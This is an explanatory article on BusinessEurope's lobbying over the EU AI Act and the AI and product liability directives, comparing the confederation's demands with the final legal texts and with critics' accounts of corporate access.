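# BusinessEurope and employer lobbying on the EU AI Act

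## What is BusinessEurope, and why does it have a say in EU rules on AI?

BusinessEurope is a Brussels-based confederation of national business and employers' federations that represents companies before the institutions of the European Union (EU). Federations from the six founding states of the European Economic Community set it up in 1958 under the name UNICE, and it took its present name in January 2007, according to the EU agency Eurofound. It works on subjects from trade and taxation to chemicals and labour law, and has worked on artificial intelligence since at least 2018. Its main focus in AI has been the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI according to risk. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. BusinessEurope lobbied while the EU institutions were writing the law and again when they came to amend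 it.

### Members, leaders and positions

BusinessEurope's direct members are federations, not firms. *What we do*, a page on its website, gives the total as 42 federations from 36 countries, some of them outside the EU. The January 2021 list in BusinessEurope's *Members* includes Germany's BDI, France's MEDEF and Sweden's Svenskt Näringsliv. BDI says it was one of the eight founders, along with Italy's Confindustria and a second German federation, BDA. There are more federations than countries because some countries have two members. Switzerland, for example, had both economiesuisse and an employers' confederation in the 2021 list. BusinessEurope calls itself the voice of 25 million businesses, but most of them can reach it only through a national federation.

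BusinessEurope's common positions start in working groups. As its *Policy committees and working groups* sets out, the federations nominate experts, who debate a proposed law and reach a consensus on how it would affect companies. BusinessEurope then publishes that view as a position paper, one of about 100 it issues each year, and its permanent staff press the institutions to take it into account. Around 60 working groups sit under seven policy committees. These in turn sit under a committee of the federations' permanent delegates, an Executive Committee that acts as the board, and the Council of Presidents, which is the general assembly.

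The papers contain what the federations could agree on, so a single member may want more, or something else. Members also lobby in their own names, so a demand from BDI or Ibec is not necessarily a demand from BusinessEurope. In 2020, for instance, Ibec, the Irish federation, sent the Commission its own response on AI policy, *Implementing an open European digital future*.

Maciej Witucki, who previously chaired the main council of the Polish federation Lewiatan, has been president since 1 July 2026. The Council of Presidents elected him unanimously for a two-year term, renewable once (BusinessEurope, 2026). The director general, Markus J. Beyrer, runs the organisation day to day and already held the post in 2018. The Digital Economy Working Group covers AI, along with data, privacy, cybersecurity and online platforms. Maxence Demerlé chairs the group, with support from staff members Svetlana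 Stoilova and Jan Rempala, and it reports to the Internal Market Committee. A separate Social Affairs Committee handles employment questions, since BusinessEurope is also a recognised "social partner" that can negotiate agreements with Europe's trade unions.

### Money and access

The Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy and their activities to that end, according to its *Guidelines*. BusinessEurope is registered under the number 3978240953-79. LobbyFacts, a website run by two critics of corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, archives the register's entries. Its page *BUSINESSEUROPE* (2024) shows the entry as of 6 December 2024. BusinessEurope declared lobbying costs of €6 million to €6.5 million for the financial year 2023. It also declared 31 full-time lobbyists. The site lists 451 high-level meetings between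 BusinessEurope and the Commission.

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives newer figures, based on register data from 11 May 2026. BusinessEurope declared at least €6 million and had held around 600 high-level meetings with the Commission since 2014, more than any other single lobby group. If the site counted meetings the same way throughout, BusinessEurope held roughly 150 in 17 months, compared with 451 in the decade before.

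None of these totals can be broken down to show spending on AI. BusinessEurope's entry gives a single sum for "all topics that matter to European companies". Its organisation chart shows two staff members for the whole digital field, which suggests that AI accounts for a small part of that sum, but this is a guess. The figures also exclude spending by BusinessEurope's members, one of which, BDI, declares at least €3.5 million. For comparison, LobbyControl lists Meta at more than €10 million and Amazon at €9 million, and those companies have a far narrower range of interests.

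Lobbyists declare these sums themselves, and some entries have been badly wrong. After the two watchdogs complained in 2025, the register's secretariat obtained changes worth €47.7 million. Most of that came from entries that were too high or that the secretariat removed. BusinessEurope's *Transparency at EU level* calls the register "a useful trust-building tool", and the confederation reports its meetings with the institutions in a weekly newsletter.

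Besides holding meetings, BusinessEurope is a member or observer of more than two dozen Commission expert groups, according to the same register entry. These include groups on data-sharing contracts and European standardisation. Officials use expert groups to collect technical advice, often well before there is a draft law.

### Large companies and other lobby groups

Large companies have a place in BusinessEurope alongside the federations. *ASGroup* (2020), an archived page from BusinessEurope's website, describes a Corporate Advisory and Support Group that offered "particular services" to selected companies, which had "an important status" in the organisation. The group had 68 members in November 2020, including Apple, Facebook, Google, Huawei, BMW, Bosch, BASF and ExxonMobil. The membership may well have changed since, but the group still exists. BusinessEurope reports that business leaders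 from it joined Witucki and Beyrer for a meeting with the Commission on competitiveness.

Critics regard such meetings as privileged access. AALEP's *Business Europe*, a hostile account on the website of an association of lobbyists, complains that no other private organisation can bring so many commissioners to a meeting, and that several of the meetings took place in the Commission's own headquarters. This is evidence that the companies have access, but it does not show how far Google or Bosch shapes a paper on AI, since the federations appoint the experts who write the papers.

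Three other groups in Brussels are easy to mistake for BusinessEurope. DIGITALEUROPE is the trade association of the digital technology industry and takes its own positions on AI. CCIA Europe, the European office of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, also speaks for technology companies, and LobbyControl describes it as affiliated with Big Tech. The members of the European Round Table for Industry are individuals, around 60 chief executives and chairs of multinationals "of European parentage" (ERT 2025). Some companies have ties to more than one group. For example, ArcelorMittal and BP were in BusinessEurope's company group in 2020, and each had someone at the Round Table in 2025.

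### How the EU makes a law, and what the AI Act is

BusinessEurope has no vote on EU legislation. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each decide what they want to change. They then settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation with the Commission, and Parliament and the Council must both adopt the result.

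A lobby group can try to keep a duty out of the Commission's draft, offer amendments to members of Parliament, or lobby governments before the trilogue. A confederation has an advantage with governments because its members can press the agreed position on their own governments. BusinessEurope also times its work to the Council presidency, which passes to a new country every six months. Its presidents met in Dublin in May 2026, before Ireland's turn, and in Vilnius in November, before Lithuania's. The Austrian federation's account of the Vilnius meeting, APA-OTS's *BusinessEurope Präsidentenrat* (2026), opens with a call for less bureaucracy.

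The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. The highest level covers practices that the EU bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The main duty for limited-risk systems is openness, so people should know, for instance, when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, which adds no new duties.

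An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and much of the later lobbying concerns one or the other. The first is through Annex I of the Act (Annex II in the 2021 proposal), which lists EU product laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a check by an independent body before sale. The second is through Annex III, which classifies systems by their use, whatever product they are part of. The listed uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and running critical infrastructure.

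The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The models behind chatbots are the best-known case. The original timetable brought in the duties by stages:

- February 2025: the banned practices
- August 2025: GPAI models
- August 2026: high-risk systems under Annex III
- August 2027: high-risk systems under Annex I

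An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI of June 2026, has since changed part of this timetable.

### The general case against more rules

BusinessEurope applies its general argument about regulation to AI. Companies already work under many laws, and each new one costs them money in legal advice and staff time, whether or not it protects anyone who was unprotected before. When two laws cover the same ground, companies pay to comply with both but the public gets only one benefit. When a law is unclear, companies cannot tell what it will cost them, and some will delay investments or make them elsewhere. BusinessEurope concludes that legislators should first show that existing law leaves a gap, and then fill only that gap.

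BusinessEurope's argument about overlap is the best supported. *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a break-in at an energy company that compromises its data. The company has to report the incident under both the directive on critical entities and NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. If the intruder used a known flaw in a product, another report is required under the Cyber Resilience Act. If personal data leaked, the data protection authority must also be notified. The first deadline is 24 hours under some of these laws and 72 hours under others. BusinessEurope adds that businesses fear their security teams will end up writing reports when they should be fixing the fault.

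Its example of unclear law is that the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation each define "substantial modification" differently. A manufacturer that updates a machine's software could therefore have substantially modified the machine under one law but not another.

These defects are real, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one BusinessEurope draws. Requiring four reports on one break-in is a reason to accept a single report for all four purposes, as BusinessEurope proposes in this case, but it doesn't suggest that any of the four laws was unnecessary or that a fifth would be.

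The argument that these costs reduce investment is weaker still. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) warns that administrative burden "could discourage investment in the development of AI systems". That is plausible, but the argument depends on how much investment would be lost, and at what level of burden. BusinessEurope's *Digital Economy* reports that fewer than 15% of businesses have built AI or big data into their operations, and takes this as a sign that legislative objectives do not necessarily lead to take-up. But the figure cannot separate the effect of regulation from other causes, such as a shortage of digital skills, which the same page names as one.

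BusinessEurope and the European Commission disagree mainly over whether there was a gap in existing law. The Commission accepts that existing law gives some protection but considers it insufficient, because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. Someone rejected by a recruitment tool may have rights under discrimination law but be unable to show that the tool treated them unfairly. If the Commission is right, BusinessEurope's own condition for legislating is met, at least for some uses of AI.

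### The first responses, 2018 to 2020

The Commission published its AI strategy, a policy document with no binding rules, on 25 April 2018. BusinessEurope replied the same day in *Europe favours a responsible Digital Single Market* (2018). Beyrer said that "only real market failures should be legislated for" and that the existing liability rules were fit for purpose. He accepted that completely autonomous systems might need adapted rules one day, but said "we are not there yet".

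The rest of the reply was friendlier. Beyrer supported investment in AI and the Commission's plan for a high-level expert group on its ethical and social questions, and said that new technologies needed trust. BusinessEurope's sharpest complaint was that the Commission was promoting AI while also hampering it by continuing to back its ePrivacy proposal on the confidentiality of electronic communications. This was an early form of the overlap argument. There was no AI law yet, so BusinessEurope objected to other rules as a burden on AI.

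In February 2020 the Commission went further and published a White Paper on AI for consultation. The White Paper presented policy options and addressed certain risks, according to the University of Vienna's *Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020). One option was binding requirements for high-risk applications. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), representing the technology industry, welcomed the White Paper and proposed its own "balanced yet effective" regulatory framework.

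In its *Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, which a Bulgarian federation republished, BusinessEurope argues that Europe should first apply its existing law to AI, because AI is a collection of technologies rather than a policy area and several areas of law already regulate it. It adds that AI is too varied for a single framework, which would be "problematic or risk stifling opportunities". It is not certain that BusinessEurope wrote the recommendations as its reply to the White Paper.

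The point about variety is a good one. Software that sorts CVs and software that helps guide a surgical robot pose very different risks, and a rule written for one may fit the other badly. But this supports regulating AI by use as much as it supports waiting. The Commission's April 2021 proposal partly took that approach, with one law for all sectors but heavy duties only for listed products and uses. By October 2021 BusinessEurope was welcoming this risk-based approach, and its objections had shifted to the law's scope and the work it would create for companies.

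## What did it ask for while the AI Act was being written, and what does the final text say?

BusinessEurope published its main paper on the AI Act on 27 October 2021, six months after the Commission's proposal. In it, BusinessEurope asked for changes to most of the provisions that determined which companies had to do what. It then issued a statement to the Council in November 2022, a joint statement with 13 other associations in February 2023 and a warning about general-purpose AI in November 2023. The table compares its demands with the Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

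| BusinessEurope's demand | The 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI | A definition close to the OECD's, built on autonomy and inference (Article 3) | Met |
| High-risk rules only where existing law leaves a proven gap | AI in products under Annex I laws stays in the class (Article 6(1)) | Refused |
| Annex III uses sorted by actual risk | An exemption for some systems that pose no significant risk (Article 6(3)) | Partly met |
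| Duties for the companies in the supply chain that can fulfil them | Separate duties for providers, deployers and makers of GPAI models | Partly met |
| Self-assessment and harmonised standards | Both, as in the 2021 proposal | Met |
| Compulsory regulatory sandboxes | At least one for every member state (Article 57) | Met |
| No broad regulation of GPAI (from 2022) | A GPAI chapter with a systemic-risk tier | Refused |

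BusinessEurope was less successful than the results suggest. The Commission had proposed self-assessment and standards from the start, for example, so BusinessEurope only had to defend them. Governments or technology companies also wanted several of the changes it sought.

### The definition of AI

The 2021 proposal defined AI as software developed with any technique on an attached list, which ranged from machine learning to statistical methods. Read literally, this covered some ordinary forecasting software. BusinessEurope called the definition too broad and recommended one from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. That definition covered systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some degree of autonomy. Nearly half of the group's 52 experts represented businesses, as Schyns (2023) notes in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory.

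The technology industry had made the same complaint a little earlier. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) called the definition too wide in August, and DOT Europe (2021), which represents internet companies, asked in September that purely statistical systems be excluded. A year later the US government told the Council's Czech presidency that the definition was "over-inclusive".

The Council then narrowed the definition of an AI system. BusinessEurope (2022) called the new wording "highly positive" because it included autonomy and was closer to the OECD's work. From then on, BusinessEurope defended the Council's version and dropped the expert group's. *Article 3* of the final text (European Commission) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

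This is roughly what BusinessEurope wanted by 2022, though older techniques can still fall under the law. European Commission guidance (2025) confirms that systems which reason from encoded knowledge may count as AI even if they have learned nothing from data. Joanna Bryson, a professor whom Schyns cites, warned that narrowing the definition made it "way too easy to argue at length in court" that the Act did not apply to a system.

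### The high-risk class, and what it means for a job applicant

Annex III lists software that ranks job applicants, so a company that sells it has to manage its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and assess it against the Act before selling it. An employer that buys the software has to assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants about it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the software played.

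If the software is outside the high-risk class, almost none of this applies. The seller saves the cost of compliance and can release the product sooner. The applicant has only existing rights, such as those under discrimination law, and may see no reason to use them. Schyns gives the example of face and voice analysis that screens out candidates with speech impairments or facial disfigurements, who may never realise that an algorithm rejected them.

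In 2021, BusinessEurope accepted that some Annex III uses needed specific requirements. It wanted "objective and clear criteria" for choosing them, and a distinction between applications according to the risk they actually pose. The Commission's draft made no such distinction, since it automatically classified any system with a listed use as high-risk.

All three institutions later moved in BusinessEurope's direction. The Council's December 2022 position exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. BusinessEurope congratulated the Council on avoiding "blanket classification", but objected that the Commission would settle the details later in an implementing act and that companies would delay investing until then. Parliament's June 2023 version let a company notify the authorities that its system posed no significant harm. During the trilogue, the Commission suggested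 a filter with three conditions. The final Act has four conditions.

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text, an Annex III system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
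- prepares the ground for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

Software that copies degrees and dates from CVs into a table could be exempt, because it turns unstructured data into structured data, which the law firm Freshfields gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that scores the same applicants on how well they would do the job could not be exempt, because that is profiling.

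Some employers wanted more than this. Uber complained that the Act treated all AI in employment as high-risk "instead of a case-by-case assessment", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. But the German trade union confederation DGB objected that the high-risk entry for employment was too narrow, because it covered only listed activities such as hiring, promotion, dismissal, task assignment and monitoring.

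The main objection to the exemption is that the company with the most to gain from it decides whether it applies. Parliament's legal service wrote that the compromise "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems are high-risk. More than a hundred civil society organisations called the exemption a dangerous loophole. Registration partly answers the objection, since authorities can see who has used the exemption and ask for their reasoning. Microsoft had wanted companies to keep their assessments to themselves unless an authority requested them. But authorities still have to take the initiative to check, and a rejected applicant is in no position to make them do so.

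BusinessEurope also did not get the clarity it asked for. Companies still have to judge whether a system is "materially influencing" a decision. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, but the Commission did not release its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation until May. BusinessEurope had correctly predicted in 2022 that companies would have to wait for secondary rules.

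BusinessEurope did not get the narrower rules it wanted for AI in products. It argued that the Act should regulate high-risk AI only "where a clear regulatory gap has been demonstrated", which would have excluded much of the AI in products covered by Annex I laws. In November 2022 it complained that the Council's text still covered many such products. BDI's *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) also asked lawmakers to remove overlaps with sectoral safety rules. The final Act keeps the Commission's original test for AI in these products.

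Whether there was a gap probably depends on the product. A law on lifts covers a door that closes on someone, but it may not cover the data behind the software that controls the door. BusinessEurope's test would have required lawmakers to check the product laws one at a time, which is slower than writing a general rule but would have shown where the duplication was. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

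### Supply chains, checks and sandboxes

An AI product often passes through several companies. One trains a model, another builds a recruitment tool on it, and an employer uses the tool. BusinessEurope wanted each duty to go to a company that could fulfil it. The 2024 Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it, and gives most of the duties to the provider. BusinessEurope conceded in November 2023 that these terms "may be sufficient" for many cases. The joint statement of February 2023 also asked for freedom to divide responsibilities by contract. Under the Act, companies can agree on how to help each other comply, but a provider cannot transfer its legal duties by contract.

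BusinessEurope also welcomed "internal-control checks", in which a provider tests its own high-risk system against the Act's requirements. The final law allows this for most Annex III systems. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of compliance, so whoever writes the standards has a lot of influence over what the law requires. Schyns objects that private companies dominate the two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, which would not disclose who sat on their AI committee.

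Regulatory sandboxes let companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The 2021 proposal let member states choose whether to have them. BusinessEurope wanted them to be mandatory, with criteria that would give companies, especially small ones, effective access. It got almost all of this in the final text. Every member state had to set up or join at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026, while companies take part voluntarily (Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). The selection criteria must be transparent and fair, and authorities must answer applications within three months (European Commission, *Article 58*).

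Governments have been slow to set up sandboxes. In August 2025 only Spain had a working one, which took in 12 high-risk systems, and 16 countries had not announced any plans. Marcelin also warns that authorities will have unequal resources and that companies may pick the least demanding scheme.

### General-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal regulated uses of AI and had no specific rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can do many things. The Council added GPAI to its drafts in late 2021, and in 2022 its French presidency proposed requirements for it. That year, BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of GPAI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It said that Europe would lose access to systems that use GPAI in high-risk areas, and that nobody knew the effect on open-source software. It asked for a full impact assessment first.

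The reasoning is that risk comes from use. A language model can write a birthday message or help reject a job applicant, and the company that trained it may not know which. Google and Microsoft made a similar argument. But the company building a recruitment tool often cannot see what data the model learned from, or correct a bias it finds. Exempting the model makers would have shifted work to their customers, and BusinessEurope's federations surely represent far more customers than model makers. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance said that large technology companies had asked some of its small firms to sign a letter against rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The alliance advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for them.

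In February 2023 BusinessEurope signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* alongside carmakers, insurers, medical technology firms, BSA (a software lobby that Microsoft created) and others. The signatories asked Parliament to include in Annex III "only use-cases that are truly high-risk", to use a definition of AI in line with the OECD's, to avoid overlaps with existing law and to take more time. The statement does not mention general-purpose AI (GPAI) by name.

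By then ChatGPT had changed the debate. Parliament's June 2023 position set duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In October negotiators considered a tiered system, with stricter rules for the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy resisted. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), they wanted codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, and legislation that focused on uses rather than on the models themselves. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

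BusinessEurope published *The AI Act's Final Stretch* on 29 November 2023, days before the final negotiation. It agreed with the three governments that "context of usage and application" should determine safety requirements, but it did not ask for codes of conduct. Its two main complaints about the latest proposals were that they had appeared abruptly, with little consultation, and that they added a new notion of "systemic risk" to the "risk", "serious risk" and "significant risk" already in the text. It also criticised the revision of the Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on defective products.

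The complaint about haste is partly fair. GPAI had been under discussion for two years, but the tiers became public only on 17 October, six weeks before the statement. Some companies were better informed than others. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained a Microsoft paper, dated four days before the tiers became public, that already argued for regulating only the most capable models.

BusinessEurope was not united. According to a footnote to the statement, Confindustria, the Italian federation, "has not found a common position among its members" on the issues in the paper. Italy's government had taken a side on foundation models, but its main business federation could not, at least on the questions BusinessEurope was raising. The footnote includes no explanation. One possible reason is a split between companies that make models and companies that buy them, but there are several others.

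The final Act has a chapter on GPAI models. Their providers must supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and those with particularly powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, according to Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk tier, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). This conflicts with BusinessEurope's principle, because the stricter duties depend on the model and not on its use.

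BusinessEurope did get one provision it had called "essential", which entitles companies that build on a model to information from its maker. The Act also defines systemic risk and limits it to the most capable models, so the term is less likely to be confused with the other kinds of risk.

BusinessEurope (2023) called the December deal "a positive step" but said the negotiators had rushed it and left many questions open. DOT Europe (2023) was more critical and described the deal as a "significant departure" from the risk-based approach.

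### Corporate Europe Observatory's case

Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group in Brussels, argues that companies used privileged access to weaken the Act and its follow-up rules. It makes this argument in three reports, which are mainly about Google, Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies and contain very little about BusinessEurope.

For the February 2023 report, Schyns used freedom of information requests, about a dozen interviews and the meeting records that members of the European Parliament had published. By mid-January 2023, members had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56%, and civil society for 13%. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. BusinessEurope was not in the top ten, although nine meetings were enough for a place. Schyns quotes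 BusinessEurope once, on general-purpose AI, changing the wording slightly but not the meaning.

*Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report, updates the figures. In 2023, up to 12 October, members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. The share was higher for senior Commission officials, at 84 out of 97. The report does not name BusinessEurope.

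Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl and published in April 2025, examines who had access to the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps GPAI providers show that they comply with the Act. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts chairing the drafting, while about 350 other organisations mostly had to submit questions and vote for their preferred ones through an app. The report cites BusinessEurope once, for a paper to the Swedish government that called copyright "the 'make or break' chapter" of the Code. The quoted passage does not show what BusinessEurope wanted the chapter to contain.

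The Commission rejected the charge. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunities. Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. But Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, also accused the Commission of giving a few US companies privileged access.

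BusinessEurope appears not to have publicly answered any of the three reports. It also did not reply in 2026 when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited it to respond to a later Corporate Europe Observatory report on a different law, the Digital Fairness Act. Nine of the other companies and associations invited to respond rejected the claims.

The meeting counts have several weaknesses, some of which Schyns acknowledges. Most members of Parliament did not have to report meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to. One political group reported no AI meetings at all. The researchers identified AI meetings mainly from their titles, so they would have missed a discussion of the Act listed under "digital policy". The figures also group Siemens, Google and small-business associations together, although they did not all want the same thing. The largest gap for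 studying BusinessEurope is the Council, where diplomats did not have to declare meetings and where national federations can lobby their own governments.

Even complete counts of meetings would measure access, not results. Meetings with members of Parliament peaked at 67 in March 2023, the month Parliament's negotiators proposed strict duties for general-purpose AI. Parliament then dropped the idea of treating all such systems as high-risk, which Corporate Europe Observatory considers a success for the lobbyists. But Parliament also adopted duties for foundation models, which the same companies opposed. Schyns had thought it "highly unlikely" that the negotiations would produce strict duties for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory says the negotiators severely weakened the duties in the end, but the final duties are binding, and many lobbyists had wanted none.

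The documents are better evidence than the counts because they can show a particular request followed by a particular edit. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for the Code of Practice to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the list of optional risks, and the next draft did so, though this doesn't prove that the request caused the change. None of the three reports links a BusinessEurope request to an edit in this way.

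## What has it sought on liability for AI harm and on AI at work?

The AI Act gives a person injured by an AI system no right to compensation. The Commission made two proposals on compensation in September 2022. One revised the Product Liability Directive (PLD), the EU's strict liability law for defective products, so that it would cover software. The other, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), would have made it easier to win a fault-based claim, in which the victim has to show that the defendant acted wrongly.

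BusinessEurope was sceptical before either proposal existed. Its January 2022 paper, *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence*, called the old Product Liability Directive "future-proof" and said that any separate liability rules for AI should rest on solid evidence and cover only specific, high-risk uses.

### One injury under three sets of rules

Suppose an insulin pump that uses AI to set the dose gives a diabetic patient so much insulin that she ends up in hospital. She knows the pump gave her too much, but she doesn't know why.

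| Point at issue | Ordinary fault rules | Fault rules with the AILD | Revised PLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the manufacturer careless? | She must prove it | She must prove it, unless the manufacturer withholds evidence | Irrelevant |
| Was the pump defective? | Not a separate test | Not a separate test | She must prove it, unless the court presumes it |
| What caused the injury? | She must link the carelessness to the overdose, and the overdose to the injury | She must link the overdose to the injury, and the court presumes the other link | She must link the defect to the injury, unless the court presumes it |
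| Can she see the manufacturer's files? | Depends on national law | By court order, if the AI is high-risk | By court order |

Under ordinary fault rules, the link between the carelessness and the overdose is the hardest part to prove. She might find out that the manufacturer trained the software on too few patients like her, but she would also have to show that this caused the wrong dose. Under the AILD, the court would have presumed that link unless the manufacturer disproved it. She could also have requested a disclosure order before suing if her claim was plausible, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains. For AI outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only where proof was excessively difficult.

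Under the revised PLD, the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction or a breach of safety rules, and her burden of proof is also eased if the technology is too complex for her to prove her case. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data. If she had wrongly lost a job or a loan because of an AI system, she would have to rely on national law, which the AILD was meant to supplement.

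### What BusinessEurope wanted in 2023

BusinessEurope responded to both proposals on 14 April 2023 with a paper, *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives*. It regards strict liability as an exception to the normal rule that a claimant has to prove fault, and it wanted the exception to apply only to physical products and the software inside them. Stand-alone software and online software services would stay outside the Product Liability Directive. If the directive did cover AI software, BusinessEurope wanted strict liability only for high-risk AI.

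This would make little difference to the patient with the pump, because the software is part of the pump. But if BusinessEurope got its first choice, a patient who took a wrong dose on the advice of a phone app would have no claim under the PLD, even if the app ran the same code. BusinessEurope argued that software developers vary widely in the risks they create and the control they have, and that victims already have remedies under national law and sectoral rules. The point about risk and control is true, but it also applies to makers of physical products.

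BusinessEurope objected most strongly to the rules on proof and evidence. It said the presumptions would make companies "guilty until proven innocent", since a manufacturer would have to prove a negative. It called the PLD's disclosure rules "entirely unacceptable" and warned of "fishing expeditions", in which claimants demand many documents in the hope of finding something useful. It also feared that competitors would use the AILD to obtain trade secrets, and that investors would fund mass claims for profit.

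The Commission's drafts already limited disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate. BusinessEurope wanted claimants to specify the documents they needed and disclosure under the AILD to be limited to records that the AI Act and certain product laws already require. The second request seems reasonable for high-risk AI, since the company would have to keep those records anyway and they probably contain much of what a victim needs.

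BusinessEurope called the AILD's fault basis "a positive feature" and agreed that people should feel safe when they use AI. It also supported a provision that removed the presumption when a claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence. But it wanted the presumption to apply only to high-risk systems, and only when a breach of the AI Act was relevant to the damage. It asked legislators to finish the AI Act first and to stop member states from adding stricter liability rules. These requests would have narrowed the AILD considerably, but BusinessEurope did not ask the Commission to drop it.

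### Was there a gap to fill?

BusinessEurope argued that nobody could point to a case that existing law had failed to resolve. The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that there were no court cases yet, and BusinessEurope concluded that the concern was "theoretical". But the Commission had also explained that there were none because most of the AI systems it was worried about were not on the market, so there would be no cases whether or not the law was adequate.

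BusinessEurope also cited the Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old PLD, which found that around 60% of claims succeeded and that most were settled. In a footnote, BusinessEurope reports other findings that are less helpful to its argument. Evidence problems defeated 40% of cases, and they arose mainly in the pharmaceutical and medical sector, which includes insulin pumps. The data also stop in 2016 and leave out people who never made a claim because they saw no way to prove it.

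In an April 2025 *Open Letter to the European Commission*, civil society groups wrote that most people would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to prove that an AI operator's faulty behaviour had harmed them. One of their examples is a consumer whom an insurer's AI system discriminates against. The revised PLD would not help that consumer, because it does not cover discrimination or allow claims against a company that merely uses a system. The groups wanted new rules that included liability without fault, the opposite of what BusinessEurope preferred.

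The letter's examples are also hypothetical, but there is some evidence from the courts. In 2014 Germany's Federal Supreme Court protected a private company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret, according to Verfassungsblog. This suggests that people can struggle to find out how a system assessed them. The ruling is better evidence for requiring disclosure than for strict liability, since a victim who can see the records may be able to prove fault.

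### What happened to the two proposals

Parliament and the Council adopted the revised PLD with software included, so BusinessEurope lost on its main point. In a reaction to the political deal that BusinessEurope's Bulgarian member republished, Beyrer said legislators "appear to have ignored some issues" fundamental to balanced rules. He named litigation funding, the burden of proof and the lack of safeguards on disclosure, and urged legislators to reconsider.

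BusinessEurope did better on some smaller points. The directive keeps a defence, which BusinessEurope had called vital, for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale. BusinessEurope had also asked for member states to get at least two years, instead of one, to put the directive into national law. They got two, with a deadline of 9 December 2026.

The AILD never reached a plenary vote. Work on it paused until the AI Act was finished, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. BusinessEurope had asked for this order, but legislators had good reasons of their own to wait because the two laws were so closely linked. The Commission updated the proposal in July 2024, announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and formally did so that October.

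Two weeks before the announcement, 12 associations published *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They argued that the EU should test the new PLD before adding anything to it, and that the AILD would disrupt contracts in which companies divide liability among themselves. The signatories included CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, MedTech Europe and SPCR, the Czech industry federation. BusinessEurope did not sign and does not appear to have called for withdrawal in its own name.

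The Commission's stated reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". There are other explanations:

- ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* connects the decision with US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of EU regulation at a summit in Paris that week.
- IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* mentions the technology industry's push for simpler rules.
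- The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, describes governments that had shown little interest from the start, and doubts about whether the EU needed the law once the PLD covered software.

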